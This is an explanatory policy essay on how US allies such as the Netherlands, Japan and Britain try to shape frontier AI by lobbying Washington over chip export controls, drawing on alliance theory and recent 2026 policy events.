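# How US allies try to shape frontier AI by lobbying Washington

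## How American policy reaches frontier AI, and how allies reach American policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China build most of them, and the frontier developers outside China are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other governments have little power over these companies because they can neither license nor tax them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the rules of such jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and found that none outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. France and Canada have their own developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, but both fall below the survey's frontier threshold for estimated training compute.

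The American government can license and tax these companies, and since 2018 it has also written more and more rules on who may buy the chips that AI runs on. US allies therefore lobby Washington to change its policies. Here, an ally is a state with a US defence treaty: the members of NATO, such as the Netherlands, Britain and Canada, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia in Asia and the Pacific. States without one, such as the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland, are partners. So is Taiwan, whose defence treaty with Washington lapsed in 1980. Many states in both groups are middle powers, which have considerable economic or diplomatic influence but not the size of the United States or China.

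### Where the chips come from

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and serving the model to users takes more chips. A developer cannot build the model without these chips, so trade rules that restrict access to them can affect AI development.

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data at high speed. The research group Epoch AI tracks these parts for the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic wafers and does the advanced packaging that binds logic to memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. A shortage of components or packaging can limit how fast frontier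 computing grows and who gets it. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain short through 2027.

Further upstream, lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most sophisticated ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* reports that Japan's Nikon is the only other maker of any size. Japan matters more elsewhere in the chain. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists Tokyo Electron among the dominant toolmakers, with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. Japanese firms also supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating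 that lithography needs. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts their share above 90%, but the analysis is unsigned and the exact figure deserves little weight.

The United States' main role in the chip supply chain is design. MacroPolo puts the US share of chip design and intellectual property at 85%, including the Cadence and Synopsys software that engineers use to lay out chips. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* adds that the United States and friendly countries control many lesser-known inputs.

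Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by one or a few firms that nobody else can soon replace. The steps also depend on one another. Epoch AI mentions reports that big chip buyers have offered to pay for the ASML machines SK Hynix needs to expand. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each hold something Washington needs, but the whole chain relies on American tools and software, which gives the United States some legal control over what those countries' companies make.

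### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the power to impose these controls, which the President must exercise mainly through the Commerce Department, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work.

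To control exports of an item, BIS first enters it on the Commerce Control List under a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The seller of a listed item may then need a licence, depending on where the item is going, what it is for and who is buying it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people. Suppliers need a licence to sell them items that they might be able to sell to others without one.

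When a seller applies for a licence, officials follow a published review policy, which ranges from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. The choice of policy can matter as much as the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which changed the odds of getting a licence even though the chips still needed one.

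A licence exception exempts a whole class of exports from the licence requirement, and a carve-out exempts a named country, company or group. Carve-outs can be short-lived. Samsung and SK Hynix had plants in China on a list of sites approved to receive controlled American goods without individual licences. BIS removed the plants from that list in September 2025, effective at the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

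The last element, and the most contentious for allies, is extraterritorial control, in which an American rule applies to goods made abroad because they contain or depend on American technology. The main instrument is the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 BIS extended it to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The rule reaches so widely because every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect American connection, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a legal note on the later rules of 2022. A Taiwanese chip can therefore fall under American law without entering the United States. BIS widened the rule again in December 2024, for chips and for the machines that make them. It exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt controls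 in line with its own, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 has all of these parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes through them:

- The items are advanced AI chips already on the control list.
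- A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.
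- The data-centre control follows a chip through later resales, and through its incorporation into a foreign product, however small the American share of that product.

The same rule removed most of the January 2025 diffusion rule, which had sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. It also removed the control on model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Export law now affects frontier AI mainly through hardware.

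### Who decides

BIS writes the rules, but it also chairs a process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2022). An ally that has persuaded Commerce may therefore still have to persuade the Department of Defense.

The White House sits above the agencies and can use export controls as leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The next month it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. A president can also leave a rule on the books but stop enforcing it, as happened with the diffusion rule for the eighteen months before its removal.

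Congress wrote the 2018 act and can amend it. It can also overturn a new rule through a special procedure that is open for 60 days, but the resolution has to become law, so it normally needs the President's signature. Congress can also legislate controls directly. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would press or force allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

### The channels open to an ally

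Because the statute gives the power to the President, a conversation between leaders is the most direct route, and a prime minister can raise chips alongside tariffs or defence. Ministers and officials do most of the detailed work, as they did when Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over controls on chipmaking machines. An ally's own statutes partly determine what it can offer in such talks, so *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines the export-control powers of individual governments, including South Korea and Taiwan.

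The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act combines these routes. In June 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met his American counterpart in Washington. It was the second visit by Dutch cabinet members in a short period, and he seemed mainly irritated afterward, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He promised a further series of meetings. By December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Appealing to Congress makes sense because the Commerce Department cannot withdraw a bill.

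Anyone, including a foreign government, may also send written comments on a BIS rule. Comments are a weaker tool when a rule takes effect before BIS has received them, because they can then improve only a later version. The rule of November 2026 took effect on the day of publication, and BIS accepts comments on it until January 19, 2027. Months of advance notice would let buyers stockpile before a control begins. GAO's *Export Controls* reports that BIS cited stockpiling as one of its concerns in the way it issued the chip rules of 2022 and 2023.

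Companies also lobby Washington. ASML's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the company's American arm filed in April 2026, names the MATCH Act and lists both houses of Congress, the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments and the White House science office among the bodies its staff lobbied. One of the four lobbyists had been a senior House staff member. ASML's Dutch company has also hired the law firm Orrick to lobby. Companies lobby through trade associations too. ASML (2026) reports about €1.77 million of association dues and similar spending worldwide in 2025, of which €1.07 million went to the Dutch employers' federation and only €60,000 to the main American chip industry association.

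ASML and the Dutch government are separate actors, and their aims may differ. ASML says its advocacy aims for market leadership, market access and better internal alignment. A Dutch government may also want market access but care about other things, such as its standing in NATO or the safety of AI models, that are not a company lobbyist's job to raise.

### What the law makes public

Two statutes govern disclosure. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers people who act within the United States for a "foreign principal", which includes foreign governments, parties, companies and individuals. The duty to disclose falls on the agent, not the government behind it. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act, and before starting work. The agent must also file the terms of the agreement, update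 the filing every six months and label any material it distributes. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Exemptions from the Foreign Agents Registration Act limit how much of this lobbying the public can see. Accredited diplomats doing diplomatic work need not register, so an embassy can lobby for years without filing anything. An agent of a private foreign company can register instead under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires less disclosure. That option is not available when a foreign government or party is the "principal beneficiary" of the lobbying, but the regulations don't define that phrase. It can therefore be unclear which law applies when a company and its home government want the same change to the same bill.

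*The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, counts only about 550 registrants and calls non-compliance common. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department expects its pending final rule to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms use. Enforcement has been quiet, but the department publicly reminded people of the penalties in September, which Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) interprets as a possible sign of more cases.

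The public record is therefore more complete for corporate lobbying than for talks between leaders. Anyone can look up which bill ASML lobbied on and which departments it approached, but the public usually learns what a prime minister asked of a president, and offered in return, only if one side discloses it.

### Three levels of success

Allied governments tend to count any concession as a win, and concessions differ a great deal in size. Three levels keep them apart.

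At the first level, an ally obtains an exemption or a change of wording, and the rest of the policy stands. Japan and the Netherlands obtained exemptions of this kind in December 2024. The exemptions were also a reward for adopting controls that Washington wanted, so an ally may have to make concessions even for this level of success.

At the second level, Washington changes the policy itself by dropping a rule, rewriting its purpose or adopting one that an ally proposed. The cause of such a change is hard to establish because American companies, members of Congress and rival agencies usually try to influence the same rule at the same time. If Washington abandons a policy after an ally objects, that alone does not show that the objection mattered.

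The third level is a change in frontier AI itself, meaning which models developers build, which companies build them, or how safely they do it. An ally can succeed at the lower levels without causing such a change. Suppose the Dutch government persuaded Congress to drop the MATCH Act. ASML would keep customers in China it might otherwise have lost, and Chinese developers might in time get more chips as a result. But OpenAI and Anthropic would probably keep training the same models and running the same safety tests.

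## The view that Washington is the most effective route for allies

One answer to the question of how an ally can affect frontier AI is that it should work mainly on American policy. No single author makes the whole case for this. Political scientists have studied how allies influenced Washington during the Cold War, and more recent writers on AI have described what allies could ask for and what they could offer in return. Together their work supports an argument in four steps:

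1. Frontier developers answer to American law.
2. Regulation by a mid-sized market constrains these developers little.
3. Washington needs supplies, sites and enforcement from its allies, so it has reasons to listen to them.
4. A change in American policy is therefore the largest effect on frontier AI that an ally can obtain.

### The four steps

The first step in this argument is the easiest to defend. Anton Leicht writes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that "policy made in the places where AI is being developed has outsized leverage", and he doesn't expect those places to change. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that every country except the United States and China already lacks the capital, energy, chips and talent to compete, and that even the most ambitious projects elsewhere would at best match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. If he is right, no ally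 will soon have a frontier developer under its own laws.

The second step is an inference from market size. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can keep its model out of that country and still sell it everywhere else. Leicht thinks losing access would harm the country, because with weaker AI its firms would lose business to foreign rivals and its government would face better-equipped attackers. A government that agrees with him will hesitate to pass a law that might drive a developer away.

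This reasoning is much less convincing for a market as large as the European Union. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts the EU's AI Act among the measures that had "profoundly changed the landscape" within little more than a year. The second step therefore applies mainly to Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which can't act through the EU as the Netherlands can.

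For the third step, Belfield lists what American AI needs from abroad: the foreign stages of the chip supply chain, AI researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap, plentiful energy for data centres in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Washington has paid large subsidies to bring chipmaking to the US, but Belfield thought it unclear how well they would work, since TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan.

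Washington also needs allies to help enforce chip controls. The controls fail if a third country becomes what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where developers can train models free of the rules, and the states in the chip supply chain would have to cut such a country off together. But if the United States comes to treat AI as a military asset, Leicht expects it to share the best systems only with countries that can guard model weights, secure their data centres and enforce export-control law. An ally may therefore have to enforce American rules to keep its access, which leaves it less to bargain with.

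The fourth step follows only if outsiders can change American policy. The political scientist Brian Bow gives a reason to think they can in *When in Rome*, a comparison of Canadian and Mexican strategies. He describes the United States as very strong abroad but very weak at home, in the sense that many separate centres of power make its policy and all of them are open to outside pressure. He concludes that a state's ability to influence American policy is one of the most important factors in its success in international affairs generally.

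### What allies achieved during the Cold War

The classic account is Robert Keohane's article "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971). Keohane argued that small allies could exploit Washington's fear that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. According to Spindel's *Arms for influence?* (2023), he advised them to play the loyal ally. A loyal ally can criticise Washington and extract more from it without endangering the alliance.

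Spindel turns this into a theory of what she calls loyalty coercion. When an ally complains that its protector is neglecting or mistreating it, other allies begin to wonder about their own position, so the protector offers something, often weapons, to quiet the complaint. An ally will try this only if the protector believes that its treatment of one ally affects its standing with the rest, and if there is an audience that cares. Whether the attempt succeeds depends largely on the ally's record of cooperation.

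Her cases also show that some allies' complaints count more than others'. In the 1960s American officials worried that if they cut security assistance to West Germany, other European allies would lose confidence in American protection. Israel tried to present itself as a similarly close ally, but European governments didn't take Washington's treatment of it as a sign of how they would be treated. Jordan instead raised the prospect of buying Soviet weapons, and Washington felt it had to arm Jordan. Spindel finds that Taiwan used loyalty coercion successfully and that Pakistan failed. These states mostly wanted more or better arms, which a protector can grant without changing its strategy.

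Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Cooperation among Democracies*, makes a larger claim, which is that West European and Canadian allies affected American decisions on matters of vital interest to the United States. His cases include the Korean War of 1950–1953, the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1958–1963 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States dominated the alliance militarily and economically throughout those years, so American weakness can't explain the results. He identifies three mechanisms:

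- The allies shared a norm of timely consultation, which gave them a chance to object before Washington had settled on a course.
- Governments used pressure at home as leverage, for example by pointing to what their own voters would not accept.
- Officials and private groups formed coalitions across borders, so that an ally's position had supporters inside the American debate.

The third mechanism may matter most. In his master's thesis, *Cooperation within nato*, Bures (1997) asked whether British and French influence came from such coalitions or from the two allies standing together against Washington. He studied Korea, the Suez crisis and the test ban talks, and concluded that both helped but the coalitions were more important. Three cases and two countries are a small sample, but the result suggests that an ally may gain more from a friendly official in the Pentagon than from another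 ally's support.

Allies have adapted to the way Washington works. Bow finds that until the early 1980s Mexico relied on formal contacts between governments and Canada on informal ties between officials. As Congress became more assertive, protectionist pressure grew and the North American Free Trade Agreement added new institutions, both countries began to lobby members of Congress and regulators directly and to use their embassies to find American partners. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act follows the same pattern. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list of tactics from the allies' side and treats lobbying, including through diasporas, as one tactic alongside bargaining and building political and institutional bonds.

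### A joint project under American leadership

Belfield applies the idea of allied leverage to frontier AI itself. He proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies (among which he counts Taiwan) and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic would train frontier models together. The members would first agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it exists. They would then build a cluster, train a model on it with risk assessments and tests throughout, and give the participating countries access. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters, and the remaining private and national projects could eventually join.

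His main precedent is the American-led programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies joined in three tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

The partnership would change who builds frontier AI and how carefully they do it, which is the third and highest level of success. Belfield compares this allied project with one run by companies and one run by the American government alone, and ranks all three on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on the question.

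Belfield argues that if Washington shut its allies out, they could try to build their own project, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and perhaps the €100 billion for AI research that the European Commission was reportedly considering. Even if that project never caught up, withholding those resources would slow the American one relative to China. But if Washington threatened to stop defending Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, those states would have to defend themselves or rely on British and French nuclear protection, and he finds both options doubtful. He calls the project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative", though it might still give allies some leverage.

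Belfield expects the American government to make the project's decisions and consult the allies that join, because a consensus rule could lead to deadlock and majority voting could let the allies outvote Washington. The allies could still complain or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Contributors can end up with little, as the Manhattan Project shows. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

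### Secure access instead of a share in control

Leicht wants middle powers to pursue the more modest goal of becoming well-protected customers. Most now get frontier AI through ordinary subscriptions, paid connections to a developer's servers, or models whose weights anyone can download. He considers none of these reliable enough for something an economy depends on. He thinks governments should instead negotiate long-term framework agreements with the major developers that cover government use and set terms for private firms.

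Leicht separates three risks that such agreements have to address. First, a supplier may raise prices or offer a worse product, so countries need to be able to switch. Second, it may cut back supply to free computing power for something else, such as a large training run. Buying from several providers in different countries and having some domestic computing capacity both help with that. Third, a supplier may cut a country off completely. He thinks no country can rule this out at a bearable cost, but secure domestic data centres for defence work would limit the damage, as would a weaker model from a company such as Mistral that European allies could share as a fallback.

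That fallback is nearly the only role he gives national models. He fears that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will keep waiting for results and will push its own firms and agencies to use an inferior product. As part of this argument, he objects to protecting a national champion with tax privileges, public contracts or burdensome rules on foreign AI. His argument doesn't count against a law requiring safety tests of every model, foreign or domestic.

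Leicht says middle powers can get good terms only if they use the bottlenecks they control and negotiate jointly. He thinks Washington has a reason to agree, because allies who find American offers too risky may try to build their own models, and American companies would then lose sales. He has also argued this from the American side, in a report he co-wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies.

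### The proposal at the G7

The heads of two frontier developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have also called for American leadership. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on June 17, 2026, they urged the creation of a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. In *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Constantin (2026) attributes this account to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and about a dozen technology executives were there. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum for testing. Constantin reports that Canada said yes to the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

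The proposal suggests that some developers would accept common rules if Washington led the writing of them. It is weaker evidence that allies would have much say in those rules. Companies that sell worldwide have their own reasons to prefer one set of standards, and a coalition can be US-led whether its other members help write the standards or simply adopt them.

These writers agree that American decisions matter most, but they want different things from Washington. Belfield wants allies inside the project that builds frontier AI, where they could affect how safely it proceeds. If Leicht's plan worked perfectly, the same companies would keep building the same models, and allies would have better contracts. Amodei and Hassabis asked for common rules. Keohane and Risse-Kappen wrote about Cold War security and recommend nothing about AI. The AI proposals all rely less on lobbying in the narrow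 sense than on what allies can supply, buy or refuse.

### Whether each ally gets a say

The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Washington needs its allies as a group, but it doesn't follow that it needs any particular one. Suppose American companies want sites with cheap power, and Canada, France and Norway can all provide them. If Canada asks for a voice in safety testing in return, the companies can build in France. The three countries could make the demand together, but each would then have a reason to drop it and take the investment.

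A country with a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands with ASML, is in a stronger position. But if the Dutch government uses that leverage to protect sales to China, it has less to trade for influence over AI models. Britain, Canada and Australia have no equivalent of ASML.

Among defenders of the Washington route, Leicht replies that allies should negotiate jointly. That would solve the problem if they kept to a common position, but he doesn't explain what would stop one of them from accepting a separate deal. Belfield replies that a joint project would have to keep most of its members reasonably content, or they would leave. This protects the majority more than any one member, and the threat to leave is strongest when it comes from a country that supplies something scarce.

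The Cold War research is a better reply, because it describes allies that got results with little to withhold. Spindel says that loyalty coercion does not depend on an ally's power to grant or refuse something of material value. Britain and Canada, with their long records of cooperation, are the kind of ally whose complaints should carry weight. But the method works only if the president cares what allies think. In Spindel's opening example, Trump announced in 2020 that he would withdraw troops from Germany, and German leaders protested. Joe Biden, whom Spindel describes as much more interested in America's reputation with its allies, later paused the withdrawal, although Germany's complaint had not changed.

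The defenders can also say they claim only that lobbying Washington is more effective than the alternatives, not that it gives each ally a large say. An Australian rule or a Canadian model might have a reliable but very small effect on frontier AI, while a change in American policy would reach most of the companies that build it. A modest chance of changing American policy could then be worth more than a near-certain small effect, provided that the chance depends on what the ally does.

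## The view that Washington decides for its own reasons

The opposing view is that what an ally does has very little effect on its chance of changing American policy. American officials decide what to restrict based on American security, business and domestic politics. They consult allies about how to carry out a decision, but not about whether to make it. When an ally seems to have won something, an American company, agency or group in Congress usually wanted the same thing already.

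The chip controls of October 2022 fit this view. The Biden administration consulted the Netherlands and Japan, but it wanted to move fast and restricted American sales to China before either had agreed to do the same. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble", because Dutch and Japanese firms could have taken over the sales that American firms gave up. Both governments joined in late January 2023. They could bargain over their own controls, but the American policy was already in force.

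CSIS thought the United States was strong enough to act alone, but only in the short term, and Allen and Goldston argue that the success of American controls depends on the allies' ability to implement them. Washington therefore needed the two governments to comply eventually, which gave them some bargaining power, but it could begin without their consent.

The claim about apparent wins rests on how lobbying works. American policymaking is open to outsiders, as Bow found, but American companies lobby too, and they have advantages. They employ voters, and their executives can give money to campaigns, which foreign governments may not do. Embassies also often hold back proposals that they know have no support in Congress, so a list of requests that Washington granted will overstate what lobbying achieved.

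### Why control of a hub works on allies too

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why a government in Washington's position can often act without its allies' agreement. New users of a payment system or an online platform tend to join the one that others already use. Traffic therefore concentrates in a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and especially in the United States. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal or physical control over one gains two powers:

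- It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.
- It can cut others off from the hub or punish them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Export licensing gives Washington some of this advantage. BIS learns from applications who wants American chips and for what purpose, and it can cut a buyer off by refusing a license.

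Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between about 11,000 financial institutions. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena. Refusing was especially hard for SWIFT because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Some Europeans protested, but the dominant group in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as Washington shared what it learned.

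The US has used the chokepoint effect against Iran both with and without European agreement. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The EU banned such services the next month, partly because of American pressure and partly because of its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman think that the EU would probably not have acted alone, and that Washington might have struggled against united European opposition. In 2018 Washington left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened SWIFT again, and this time the EU resisted. SWIFT still cut off key Iranian banks, publicly giving the stability of the financial system as its reason.

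The 2018 case is more worrying for allies. SWIFT was based on allied territory and subject to European law, but it disconnected Iranian banks despite European objections because American sanctions could hurt it badly. ASML is in a similar position. The Dutch government licenses its exports, but the US foreign direct product rule can also apply to its machines.

Farrell and Newman find that the main limits on American power over a hub are often domestic. They argued that in internet services, Washington could use the panopticon effect without its allies' consent but couldn't use the chokepoint effect, because it had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control and had few legal tools to compel companies. It also believed that an open internet served American interests. Washington has since become less restrained. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago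 Policy Review, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to block foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the order lasted 18 days.

The theory does allow for some allies to have influence. When several states each control a hub, Farrell and Newman expect that they may have to coordinate before any of them can use its hub as a weapon. The Netherlands and Japan should therefore have some influence over controls on chipmaking machines, but under the theory, states without a hub, such as Britain, have little reason to expect any.

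### The fear of abandonment

An ally with leverage may still bargain weakly. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984) describes how every member of an alliance has to balance the fear of abandonment, in which its partner fails to support it, against the fear of entrapment, in which the partner drags it into a conflict it doesn't want. Firm support for a partner makes abandonment less likely, but it can also encourage the partner to take risks.

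The ally that needs the alliance more has less bargaining power. Before the First World War, France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on France, so France tightened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France could get Britain to make the firmer promise. Snyder adds that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state bargaining power, because its partner can't take support for granted.

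In NATO, he writes, the European members depend on the United States directly for their own defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. A Dutch minister who comes to Washington to discuss export licences knows that the same government helps defend the Netherlands, even if no American official mentions troops.

Snyder's theory can also explain the Cold War successes that Risse-Kappen describes. Snyder thought the alliance dilemma was milder in a contest between two superpowers, because Washington had its own strategic reasons to defend Europe. He thought this was a major reason conflict persisted inside NATO, since allies who feel safe are freer to object. If American protection is now less certain, the same governments may object less, and the 1950s and 1960s become a poor guide to what they can achieve.

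However, Washington can use the threat of withdrawing protection only while it still provides it. In the Defense News opinion piece *NATO foreshock runs deep through the Netherlands to China* (2024), Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Dutch think tank Clingendael says that a smaller American role in NATO would probably reduce American leverage over technology transfers to China. Doubt about American support may make an ally more compliant, but an ally that expects to lose that support anyway has less reason to accept American demands on chips.

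### What the Trump administration asks of allies

The administration conducts much of its AI diplomacy through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI models. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, announced it in December 2025. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht says the United States offers allies access to American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for their chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. He thinks this moves the basis of American alliances from shared values to mutual technological leverage.

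Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes an interview in which Trump described America's large lead over everyone else as a "problem" and warned that Europe was losing its way "entrepreneurially". Helberg has dismissed digital sovereignty, the push for homegrown AI infrastructure, as "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was still keeping Europeans from the company's best models. When Washington lifted the order, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

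In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The letter would bar members of Pax Silica from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said. The immediate target was a rival AI organisation that China had launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. In Stanciuc (2026), *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, an unnamed American official questions whether a country that signs up with China can credibly be a trusted partner. The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first.

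Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft never names China. Its wording is broad enough to cover an AI project that Japan, South Korea and Europe might set up among themselves. Brookings expects that if they tried, Washington could discourage them by putting conditions on chip licences or using security relationships. This forecast combines the two theories, because Washington would be using both its control of a hub and its allies' fear of abandonment.

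Other analysts worry more that American policy keeps changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Trump loosening controls on certain advanced chips while Congress pushed to tighten them, which left the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan unsure what to plan for. Chicago Policy Review urges Washington to agree on a framework for access before its improvised decisions become "a hierarchy that no ally helped design". Leicht cites Britain, which had signed a technology agreement with the United States. In December 2025 the administration reportedly stopped carrying it out to win British concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy matters.

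Leicht nevertheless sees some hope in the new approach. He argues that shared values and strategic logic have not protected alliances from changes in domestic politics, and that an ally that keeps producing something America needs may get more reliable treatment. Washington also has a commercial reason to avoid driving customers away. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, told a panel that after the Anthropic order much of the world would probably lean, at least slightly, towards Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. This gives allies influence as a group of customers, but it doesn't show that a request from any one of them would succeed.

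### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations on three questions, which the record can help to answer.

| Question | If allies can move Washington | If Washington decides for its own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Do requests succeed without American backers? | Sometimes, especially for allies with a chokepoint or a long record of cooperation | Almost never |
| Do named countries get special treatment? | Yes, and close allies that ask for it do better than other states | Only when it suits American interests, so a useful partner may do better than a close ally |
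| Do gains last? | Yes, even after a change of president or of American interests | Only as long as the American reason for them lasts |

Whether a request had American backers is the most informative question, but also the hardest to answer. American companies and agencies do much of their lobbying in private, so a request that seems to have had no American support may have had plenty. A request that failed without American support is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ally may have asked for too much or offered too little.

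Special treatment counts as influence only if it follows a request. If American officials put Japan on a list of trusted countries before Japan asked, the listing is evidence of Washington's view of Japan, not of Japanese lobbying. The evidence for influence would be stronger if a country changed category after a campaign while similar countries that hadn't campaigned did not. A refusal is also informative when the country is a close ally, as when Britain failed to get a carve-out in 2026.

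How long allies' gains last depends partly on how stable American policy is in general. If Washington withdraws a concession to the Netherlands after a year, and withdraws concessions to Nvidia just as quickly, the cause is more likely to be unstable policy than allies' weakness or Washington's indifference to Dutch wishes. A fair test therefore compares what allies obtained with what American companies obtained from the same administration.

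Allies' gains in particular may also fade, because Washington is trying to build at home the capabilities it now needs from them. Leicht thinks this will make allies suspect that any deal is temporary. Chicago Policy Review argues that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to reproduce what it provides. If they are right, an ally's leverage could shrink even if it honors every deal.

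### When allies and Americans want the same thing

Those who think allies influence Washington can reply that these tests treat two causes as alternatives when they often work together. Risse-Kappen's allies got results partly by forming coalitions with people inside the American government. On his account, an American backer is part of how allied influence works, so finding one can't show that the ally had no effect. Causes also worked together in the 2012 decision on SWIFT, where American pressure on Europe combined with Europeans' own worries. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side would have managed easily without the other.

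This reply is correct, and it limits what the test of American backers can show. An ally's success without an American backer would be strong evidence of allied influence, but a success with one leaves the question open. The American backers might have been enough on their own, as someone might argue about the chip companies that lobbied against the diffusion rule. Or the ally might have made the difference in a close decision, or given a sympathetic official an argument to use against colleagues. Only evidence from inside the process, such as an official's account of what changed the decision, can separate these possibilities.

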